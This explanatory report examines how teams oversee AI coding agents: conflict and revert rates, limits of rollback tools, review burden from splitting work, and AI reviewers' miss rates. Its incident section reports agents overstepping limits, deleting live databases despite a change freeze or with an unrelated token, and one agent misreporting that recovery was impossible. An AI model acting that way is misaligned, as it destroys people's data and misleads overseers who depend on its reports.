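Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that developers should control the size of agents' changes. Their data support this for tiny changes, but the conflict rate hardly rises after about 25 lines. A developer who splits a 250-line change into ten pull requests of 25 lines could face more conflicts. If each small pull request had an independent 30% chance of a conflict, three would conflict on average, while the single large one would have about a one-in-three chance. The small conflicts would probably be easier to resolve, and merging quickly would prevent some of them.

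The figures also exclude every merged pull request, because Git doesn't record conflicts that developers resolved before merging. Conflicts may be why some of the remaining pull requests weren't merged. Codex opened more than two thirds of these and had about twice Copilot's conflict rate, so differences between agents could affect how the conflict rate varies with size. The figures don't include a comparison with pull requests opened by people.

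### How often teams revert agents' work

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for later commits whose messages indicated a revert:

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
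| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance could easily explain. Claude Code's pull requests were more than nine times as large as people's, yet teams reverted them about as often. Size may matter little, or large changes may contain more faults but be harder to revert. Claude Code's revert rate is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only 267 merged pull requests.

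All these rates may be too high, because Kraishan looked for reverts in the file each pull request had changed most, and those reverts could have undone somebody else's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* counted individual commits and found much lower rates. Claude Code's rate was 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for people in the same projects, but the agent OpenHands had a rate of 1.38%, compared with 1.03% for people. Neither study comes from a company that sells agents, and neither suggests that teams revert agents' work far more often than people's.

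There is less data on how long recovery takes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a confirmed fix within 30 days, and half of the first fixes came within a week. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened about 70% of the fixing pull requests. The times are measured from the merge, so they include both the time people took to notice a fault and the time needed to repair it. They also leave out faults that took more than 30 days to fix, which would include the worst silent defects.

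### What common safeguards can't restore

Developers have several ways to limit a mistake or go back to an earlier state:

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Saves a version of the project's files | Work nobody had committed |
| Checkpoint | Saves the files, and sometimes the conversation or a database, at one moment | Good work done since then; effects on outside services |
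| Separate working copy | The agent edits its own copy of the project | Databases and accounts that both copies use |
| Feature flag | A switch turns new code off without a new release | Data the new code has already changed |
| Staged release | A few users get the new version first | Harm to those users |

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) gives an example of the first limit. An agent erased uncommitted notes by running a Git command that resets files to their last commit. To prevent a repeat, the author added a check that runs before the agent's commands.

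Staged release also makes a rare fault harder to notice. If the booking service takes 2,000 bookings a day and a fault affects one in 500, releasing the new version to everyone would have a 98% chance of exposing the fault on the first day. If only 5% of bookings go through the new version, the chance falls to 18%. The team would have to wait longer before expanding the release, but far fewer customers would be affected in the meantime.

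Recovery tools often restore less than users expect. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using such tools with 38 coding agents and related systems. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports, and rolling back in one of 15. A user of the agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents it had delegated to.

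These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, where few people post to say that "undo" worked. The comparison between tools is a little more informative. Logs of the agent's actions led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failed outright, because users could see what had happened and repair it themselves. Logs may therefore be more useful for recovering from a mistake than for noticing a wrong result.

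Restoring a checkpoint can create a new problem if it no longer matches the state of outside systems. Suppose an agent refunds a customer and then crashes. A developer restores a checkpoint from before the refund, and the agent refunds the customer again. Payment services can reject an exact repeat of a request, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents produced different requests after a restore that got past this protection. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested five agent frameworks and found that such mismatches kept occurring.

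The usual remedy for an outside effect is compensation, a second action that counteracts the first, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Hapuarachchi found research prototypes that do this automatically, but none of the 38 systems in practical use offered it for an agent's actions. Compensation also doesn't undo everything. A customer who gets a refund for a wrongly booked room still didn't have the room they needed that afternoon, and someone who was sent a mistaken email still has it after a correction arrives.

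### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a live database after nine days of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. The app was a demonstration, though the data were real, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

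The agent's access to live data mattered most. The app used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and the warnings did not remove the agent's access. Backups existed, but the agent reported that recovery was impossible, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described how to roll back. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit then separated development databases from live ones.

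Replit now lets customers restore a live database to an earlier moment. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the cheaper Core plan keeps seven days of history. That is plenty for a deletion, which people notice at once. But if an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for eight days, the customer will need an older backup, and restoring it would also remove every correct record added since.

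Alexey Grigorev describes the second incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had switched to a new laptop and the file was still on his old one, so Terraform started creating duplicates of systems that already existed.

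Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the new list with the old one, then said it would be "cleaner and simpler" to delete everything through Terraform. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't intervene. But the old list covered the live systems of his online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Terraform deleted them all, along with the automatic backups.

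Poor visibility of the system's state was probably the main cause. The request was narrow and the agent announced what it would do, but Grigorev hadn't noticed that the list had changed, so he didn't know what the command would delete. Broad permissions made the mistake possible. Against Claude's advice, Grigorev had used a shared setup for the website and the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month. AWS found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

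He now runs Terraform commands himself and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read. This would reveal an unusable backup before anyone needed it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Crane could see.

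Permissions mattered most here. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete data. Railway, the company that hosted the database, says in its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) that narrower tokens were available, but admits that its website didn't make the choice clear. Railway also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deleted data immediately when a program sent the request.

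More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and staff were rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers waited to collect their cars. Railway eventually restored the data from its own copies, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to requests from programs too.

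Another customer had run into the same problem 11 days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. We don't know whether Railway could have recovered that data as well. Incidents that get a lot of attention may get more help, so we can't estimate the usual chance of recovery from three recoveries out of three.

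Making the tasks smaller would have done little to prevent the last two incidents, since "delete the duplicates" and a routine fix in a test environment were already small. A rewrite of the whole booking service can be safer than either if the agent works on a copy of the data and has no access to live systems. The team can delete a bad result, as Krieger did with two complete versions of his port.

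## What does dividing work into small tasks cost the people who review it?

Dividing an agent's work into smaller pieces usually makes more work for reviewers, because they have to find out what each piece is for before they can judge it. The extra work is modest for pieces of a few hundred lines but grows quickly for smaller ones. Small pieces also make it harder to notice some problems, such as duplicated code, that a reviewer can find only by looking beyond the diff. But reviewers currently seem to be overloaded mainly because agents produce a lot of code and much of it needs correcting, and dividing the same code differently doesn't reduce the amount of code or the corrections it needs.

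### The fixed cost of each piece

A reviewer can't judge a change straight away. They have to stop what they were doing, read the description, and remember or find out how the surrounding code works. If this takes *f* minutes for each piece, whatever its size, the time needed to review *L* lines in pieces of *s* lines is

time = (*L* ÷ *s*) × *f* + *L* ÷ *r*

where *r* is the reading speed. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 lines and the reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. The reading takes 400 minutes however the developer divides the code, so only the first term changes:

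| Lines per piece | Pieces | Total if each piece has a fixed cost of 10 minutes | Total if the fixed cost is 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 600 minutes | 440 minutes |
| 500 | 4 | 440 minutes | 408 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1 | 410 minutes | 402 minutes |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to prepare for each piece, whatever its size, splitting a task into four pieces instead of one adds 30 minutes, and splitting it into 20 instead of four adds another 160. A five-line fix takes one minute to read, so preparation takes up nearly all of its review time.

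Those 160 minutes may still be worthwhile. If the 2,000 lines contain 20 defects and reviewers catch 10 percentage points more of them in the smaller pieces, they find two more defects, or one for every 80 extra minutes. That saves time overall if a missed defect would take a day to fix. But reviewers could also keep the four larger pieces and use the 160 minutes to read more slowly, at about 214 lines an hour, and it isn't clear which approach would catch more defects.

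The formula underestimates the time needed to review a single large piece, because nobody reads attentively for 400 minutes without a break. A reviewer who reads for an hour at a time needs seven sessions for 2,000 lines. Regaining the context takes ten minutes each time, which brings the total to 470 minutes. Seven pieces of about 300 lines would take just as long, so once a piece fills a session, making it larger saves almost no time.

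The fixed time per review is also lower when one person reviews related pieces in a row, with the context still fresh. If it falls to two minutes, 20 small pieces require no more fixed time than four large ones did at ten minutes each. The same 20 pieces would take much longer to review if they arrived over three weeks, in between other people's changes.

### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers at a large software company how AI-written code has changed their work. The paper doesn't name the company, but most of the researchers work at Microsoft. The team interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026.

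| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
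| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Reviewers also complained about the number of changes. Keeping up had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Fifty-six percent said review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Splitting the oversized changes to address the complaint about size would give reviewers even more changes to keep up with.

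The table shows that descriptions are less likely to lack context than they used to be, but authors are more often unable to explain their changes. This is probably because agents now write the descriptions, so a good description is no longer a sign that the author understands the code. One interviewee said that when reviewers ask why something is there, the answer is sometimes "AI just did this and I left it like that."

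This makes each review slower. Another interviewee used to read a trusted colleague's code less rigorously, but now scrutinizes every pull request as they would an intern's, because it isn't clear how much of it the colleague has checked. Each pull request also adds a fixed amount of work for its author. One developer could produce five a day but then had to handle the comments, restart the builds and look after each of them. Some interviewees found they switched between changes more often than before, while others regarded switching as a normal part of the job. The study doesn't measure how long a switch takes, so the ten minutes in the formula remains a guess.

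The researchers emailed the survey to 28,130 people, but only 9% answered at least the opening questions and only 6% finished. People fed up with review may have been more willing to reply. The questions about what has changed since AI rely on memory, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each of those in the table. Most of the interviewees were among the company's busiest reviewers, so it isn't surprising that all 24 had trouble keeping up. Still, the gap between 60% and 13% on oversized changes would be hard to explain by a biased sample alone.

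The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) says this is more than developers want, citing earlier research in which their ideal was about 7% of working time, or just under three hours in a 40-hour week.

### More code, longer waits

Surveys show what reviewers feel, but company records can show what happens to the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work. They compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened anyway. They updated the paper in November, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new results:

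| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished work (issues marked as resolved in Jira, a task tracker) | No significant change | +14%, borderline significant |

In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56%, and reviewers wrote 39% more comments on each change.

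It makes sense that waiting grew faster than the number of changes. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. If reviewers can handle *m* changes a day and *a* arrive, the average time from submission to approval is 1 ÷ (*m* − *a*) days. For a team that can handle ten changes a day and receives six, that is a quarter of a day. If the team receives eight, the average doubles to half a day, although the number of changes has risen by only a third. Splitting the same code into more pieces doesn't by itself lengthen the wait this way, because each piece takes less time to review. But each piece also adds a fixed amount of review time, which uses up some of the spare capacity that keeps a queue short.

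Waiting for review is especially a problem when the pieces of a task depend on each other. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a junior engineer, interviewed for Chen and Stratton's paper, whose changes needed approval from one senior colleague who could look at them about once a week. At that rate, a task in four pieces would take about four weeks if the agent waited for each approval. If it didn't wait, it could build three pieces on a mistake in the first, and preventing that is one of the main reasons to divide a task.

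Most of the delay may be time a change spends waiting for someone to review it. Woodruff reports that the paper estimates a 43% rise in review labour. With 36% more pull requests, that is only about 6% more labour per pull request, if the two figures are comparable.

New hires can't quickly shorten the queue, because 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

### Is the problem size or quality?

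Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often after their firms adopted agents, while the size of pull requests stayed flat, according to an AI-generated Pipeline Mag article about the 718-firm version of the paper. The paper itself broadly supports both results. Its abstract reports that a larger share of code updates needed revision, and 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests is only about 6% more lines per pull request. The November totals give almost the same increase in lines per pull request.

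Reviewers send back changes almost twice as often, although the average pull request hasn't grown. This suggests that the main problem is worse drafts from the agents rather than larger ones.

Other explanations are possible. Some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which would increase requests even if the code hadn't changed. Reviewers may also have become more suspicious, or developers may be giving agents harder jobs. And a flat average could hide a mixture of tiny changes and huge ones.

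If draft quality is the main cause, smaller tasks will help only as far as they lead agents to write better code. Poor drafts add more review time when the work is split into small pieces, because a reviewer has to regain the context each time a piece comes back. If every piece comes back once, the time spent getting the context doubles. Twenty pieces of 100 lines then take 800 minutes and four pieces of 500 lines take 480, not counting time to reread code. In practice, each small piece should be less likely to come back because it has less in it that could be wrong, but review would take even less time if the developer checked the draft before asking a colleague to look at it.

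Chen and Stratton's results also conflict with one part of the survey by Newman and colleagues. Chen and Stratton found that reviews became longer and drew more comments, while bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. In the survey, people who said their reviews had become less thorough than they wanted far outnumbered those who said the opposite. Woodruff had argued that most teams using AI end up approving code as a formality, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's findings on review length and comments.

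Both findings could be right, since reviewers may write more comments because there is more to fix and still feel that they have missed things. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be more disciplined than most, as Woodruff points out, and a count of bug reports doesn't include outages. The survey is better evidence of strain than of missed defects. The company records are better evidence of what reviewers did, but they can't show which defects the reviewers missed.

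*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Review* (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had publicly committed to doubling its output. The load on each reviewer rose even more there, roughly doubling, but the merge and revert rates held steady. Automated review overtook human review during the same period, so the steady rates are weak evidence that people coped with twice as much reading.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between writing code and finishing software. They combined records of AI use with the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. Developers made 180% more commits with the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. According to the abstract, the gain was only 50% for the number of projects and 30% at a later stage of production. If 2.8 times as many commits go into 1.5 times as many projects,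 the average project has nearly twice as many commits as before.

That doesn't prove each project has twice as much to review, because a single pull request can contain many commits. The drop could also come from other steps people still do by hand, such as deciding what to release. MIT Sloan's summary of the study attributes the drop to manual decision-making in general.

### Where changes have grown

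Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of lines per change landed by a person grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to agents. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

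Taken together, the two increases mean about three times as many lines per developer (2.059 × 1.51 = 3.1). The formula gives a rough idea of what this does to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer used to receive ten changes of 100 lines:

| | Before | After Meta's growth | The same code in 100-line changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10 | 15 | 31 |
| Lines | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Fixed cost, at 10 minutes each | 100 minutes | 150 minutes | 310 minutes |
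| Reading, at 300 lines an hour | 200 minutes | 620 minutes | 620 minutes |
| Total | 300 minutes | 770 minutes | 930 minutes |

Going back to 100-line changes might help the reviewer catch more, but it would add 160 minutes to a job that has already grown by nearly eight hours. Most of that growth comes from reading, which splitting the changes can't reduce.

It is hard to say whether Meta is typical. Houck reports in a newsletter from the analytics company DX that the median pull request in DX's data grew by 64%. Jellyfish found 18% more code in AI-assisted pull requests, but Chen and Stratton found hardly any growth using Jellyfish's data. They estimated the effect of adoption on whole firms, in which some developers may hardly use agents, while Jellyfish's 18% describes only the pull requests that involved AI. Meta may also be unusual because it makes heavy use of AI tools that edit code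 in bulk. So a team should measure its own pull requests before deciding that size is its problem.

### What a small diff hides

A small diff shows clearly what has changed, but very little of the code around it. This makes some problems harder to see.

The simplest problem is duplicated code. Suppose a developer asks for three features of a booking service in separate tasks: new bookings, edits and recurring meetings. In each task, the agent writes a new rule for overlapping times. Each rule is correct, and each diff looks fine. A year later, the company decides to leave 15 minutes between meetings for cleaning, and an agent changes only one of the three rules. A reviewer could have prevented this by asking the agent to reuse the first rule, but only if they knew it existed.

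In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of reviewers said they saw, at least half the time, code that repeated existing functions. Reviewers were more likely to say this had become more common (39%) than rarer (26%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Architectural drift is a slower version of the same problem, in which code gradually stops following the agreed design. For instance, every part of the booking service might be supposed to get room prices from one central component. An agent working on one small task reads the price directly from the database because that is quicker, and agents on later tasks copy the shortcut. No single diff does much harm, but after 20, nobody can change how the service stores prices without breaking something. One interviewee had seen agents find poor code, take it for the project's usual style and write more of it.

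Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers look beyond the diff. Farrag checked whether each of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects named a function, file or other item that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one pull request, an agent had changed documentation about evaluating data, and the reviewer suggested highlighting a more common function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

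Such comments made up 6.5% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many references. The method also can't count cases where a reviewer should have pointed to existing code but didn't know about it, which is when duplicate code passes review.

These comments were more common in larger projects, where a diff shows a smaller part of the whole. The odds rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the share were 6.5% in a project with 300 code files, it would be about 8.6% in one with 3,000. The rise seems to level off in the largest projects. Farrag expected agents to need more of these pointers than people, but comments on human pull requests showed much the same pattern, so the problem comes from looking at a small part of a large system, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

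Reviewers don't always discuss the design, even when a change clearly affects it. Earlier research that Farrag cites found that developers discussed the architectural impact of only about a third of the changes that significantly altered a system's structure.

### Faults between correct changes

Two changes can each be correct and still cause a fault together. Suppose two agents work on the booking service at the same time. The first changes cancellation so that the service marks a booking as cancelled instead of deleting it. The second simplifies the overlap check so that it refuses a booking if the records contain any other booking for that room and time. With both changes in place, the service refuses new bookings for a room and time even after the original booking has been cancelled.

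Each change is correct for the code its agent started from, and both pass their tests. After the merge, nobody can book a room that someone else has cancelled. Git reports no conflict because the agents edited different files, and a reviewer who sees only one of the two diffs cannot notice the fault.

The team could run every test again on the combined code before releasing it. That catches the fault only if one of the tests cancels a booking and then books the same room. The person most likely to think of that test is someone who knows about both changes.

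With *n* pieces, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could interact in this way. Four pieces make six pairs, and 20 make 190. The same lines would have affected each other inside one large change, but dividing the code means that more of these interactions cross from one review into another, where no single diff shows both sides. The risk is greatest when agents write the pieces in parallel, because an agent that writes them in order can at least test each piece against the earlier ones.

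There is little evidence on how often this happens. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that developers on their team sometimes had several open pull requests that depended on each other, so nobody could tell what merging one would do. Another described a small AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have changed how nearly everyone using the product viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. These are anecdotes, and in the second, the fix affected older code rather than another new change.

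### Who reviews in open-source projects

In a company, a change's author and reviewer usually have the same employer, which can weigh one's time against the other's. In an open-source project, a stranger can ask an agent for ten small improvements in an afternoon, and a volunteer then has to repeat ten times the work that every review requires, however small the change. Each review also takes more work when the contributor is a stranger, because the maintainer has to find out whether the contributor understands the code and will answer questions about it.

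The work of reviewing tends to fall on one person. Note's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes how Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests on GitHub by who had reviewed them. Usually one developer read the change and nobody else on the project saw the code. That developer is then the only person who could notice that two changes don't fit together.

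In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were willing to review such work if it had a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would respond to comments and maintain the code later. The researchers call the work that falls on reviewers when these conditions aren't met "reviewability debt". Even a ten-line change can carry a lot of it if nobody can explain why the project needs the change.

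Some projects have started to protect their reviewers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Such defences can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In another study they cite, covering 294 projects, maintainers merged work from one-time contributors 18% less often than researchers estimated they would have without the flood of AI contributions. Some of the rejected work may have been poor, but a newcomer with a sound five-line fix also finds it harder to get a maintainer's attention.

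### Would larger, coherent changes suit people better?

Some developers think reviewers should look at larger units and concentrate on the design. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* argues that developers write code with an idea in mind, such as reorganising how users log in, but that review tools show only isolated diffs. Reviewers then have to reconstruct the idea from the pieces. Splitting one idea into 20 pull requests would make that harder.

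In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Developers also tend to discuss a design less before they submit the code, partly because an agent can build a version so quickly that trying an idea is easier than talking about it. One team reviews the design document and the code in the same pull request and treats the document as more important. In such a team, the pull request may be the first time anyone else sees the design, so it helps if the reviewer can see the whole design there.

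A larger unit would also let the reviewer see related changes together, such as cancellation and the overlap check. This is probably a better reason to use larger units than saving the reviewer's time. If each review has ten minutes of fixed overhead, combining four 500-line pieces into one saves only half an hour out of more than seven hours.

But a reviewer who looks only at the design won't notice that the agent wrote ≤ where it should have written <. Tests, another person or an AI reviewer would have to catch that kind of mistake. The survey respondents who had moved toward design also complained about oversized changes, and those surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted a limited scope. If anything, the detection experiments described earlier also favour smaller changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more design problems when they review a larger unit.

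Review also spreads knowledge of the code, as Houck points out, and people may learn less from a design summary than from reading the code. Most reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from people who already knew the code, so a team that stops reading the code would gradually lose the reviewers it depends on. Reviewers are divided on whether this has begun. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 43% said review had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed.

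A team can avoid both one huge diff and 20 unrelated ones by having the agent write small pieces that each serve one purpose, then giving them to one reviewer together with a single explanation of the design. The reviewer can judge the plan first and read the pieces in order, without repeating most of the preparation that each separate review would need. For the booking service, the reviewer would see the overlap rule, the edit page and recurring meetings in the same session, when three copies of one rule would be hard to miss.

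## Can AI reviewers or selective review let people oversee larger tasks?

AI reviewers and selective review can help a person oversee somewhat larger tasks, but neither is reliable enough for people to stop reading important code. In a test from November 2026, the best AI reviewer accepted 45% of the faulty changes that had passed their tests. Teams can save time by reading only the riskiest changes, but the method in the main study of how to choose them predicts how much discussion a change will cause, not whether it contains a mistake.

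An AI reviewer that halves the share of mistakes that get through could let a developer delegate twice as much code without letting more mistakes through. This works only if the reviewer does as well on large changes as on small ones, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### What AI reviewers miss

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but the researchers used stronger tests and a set of written rules to class 55 of them as silent defects. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

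| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort | Correct changes rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 |

False alarms were rare and more effort helped, but even the best model let through nearly half of the wrong changes. The true miss rate may be lower, because the stronger tests sometimes require too much. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, an AI model judged that the original problem description doesn't require what the failed test checks, so a reviewer who accepted one of those may have been right. Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes in training, so it might do better or worse on new code. Shen and Zhang work on a tool that puts an AI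 review before every merge, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced bugs in real projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the 174 known bugs. Even a third is useful, because whoever reviewed these pull requests before they were merged had missed the bugs. But the researchers had made the task easier by removing bugs that an AI model considered impossible to spot from the code. The strongest reviewer used GPT-5.2, so newer models may find more.

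The commercial reviewer in the study, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can therefore still miss important bugs.

This is a reason to be cautious about companies' own figures. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its own AI review system. A comment doesn't always mean a defect was caught, and the announcement doesn't estimate how many defects the system missed. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, although some engineers may have ignored bad comments instead of marking them.

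Anthropic also reports an average of 7.5 findings in changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50. That is fewer than 7.5 findings per thousand lines in the large changes and more than ten in the small ones. As with SmartBear's figures for human reviewers, these averages don't show whether the system misses more in large changes.

The system may well be better than the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Each review uses several agents, takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, compared with about 12 cents for Opus at high effort. In one case, the system found that a routine-looking one-line change would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

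Microsoft researchers found that AI review wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up. One reason may be that somebody usually still has to read the AI reviewer's reports.

### Why evidence matters more than the reviewer's size

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI reviewer needs to judge a stronger agent's work. They collected 411 traces for which they knew whether the agent had solved the task. The main set contains 154 traces from GPT-5.4, which had failed in 101 of them, usually by leaving something out.

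In one case, an agent had to make a Django search filter reject anything except true or false. It added a check that the value was True or False, along with a test. The code and the trace both looked complete, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1.

When reviewers saw only the code change, they accepted nearly everything. In a trial set of 32 traces, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects from the code change alone. The researchers then gave it an organised but unverified summary of the changed code, the requirements and what might be missing. GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good changes, so the summary had mostly made it more likely to reject any change.

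The results changed when reviewers also saw how the code had done in the project's official tests. These figures cover another 122 traces, 90 of them defective. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Reviewer | Unchecked summary: defects caught | Unchecked summary: good changes rejected | Official results: defects caught | Official results: good changes rejected |
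|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The reviewer model's size predicted little about its performance. With the unchecked summary, the 8B model caught 70% of the defects and the 235B model only 28%. But the 8B model rejected good changes slightly more often than bad ones, so its higher catch rate doesn't show better judgment. The models also come from different companies and differ in much more than size. Still, giving a reviewer solid evidence made a far bigger difference than choosing a larger model.

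Reviewers' performance when they saw the official test results is an upper limit that a team can't reproduce in practice. Guo and colleagues used the same tests to decide which changes were defective, so a reviewer who saw the results only had to repeat the answer. For new work, these tests usually don't exist yet, and a team that had them could block any failing change without a reviewer.

The researchers also tried a method that a team could use. An AI model writes a test for the requested behaviour, and the system keeps the test only if the old code fails it. The system then accepts the change if the new code passes the test and rejects it otherwise. When there is no usable test, the 8B model decides. This method caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good changes, mostly in cases that the 8B model decided.

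Passing one of these generated tests was very weak evidence that a change was good. Only 30% of the changes that passed were good, compared with 26% of all changes in the set. Failing was somewhat stronger evidence of a defect, since 82% of the changes that failed were defective, compared with 74% overall.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and 20 of them are faulty. If the error rates from the two studies held, the reviewers would do this:

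| | Faulty changes rejected | Good changes rejected | Left for a person to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests and the 8B model | 15 of 20 | 53 of 80 | 68, plus undecided cases |
| Opus 5.5 at high effort | 11 of 20 | 5 of 80 | 16 |

The studies used different changes, so the table can't show which method is better in general, but it shows why false alarms matter. With the generated tests, a person would still have to examine most of the work. With Opus, they would examine only 16 changes, but nine faulty ones would go unread. A person who read all 100 might not do much better. People fixed only 39% of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, although those tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

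### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

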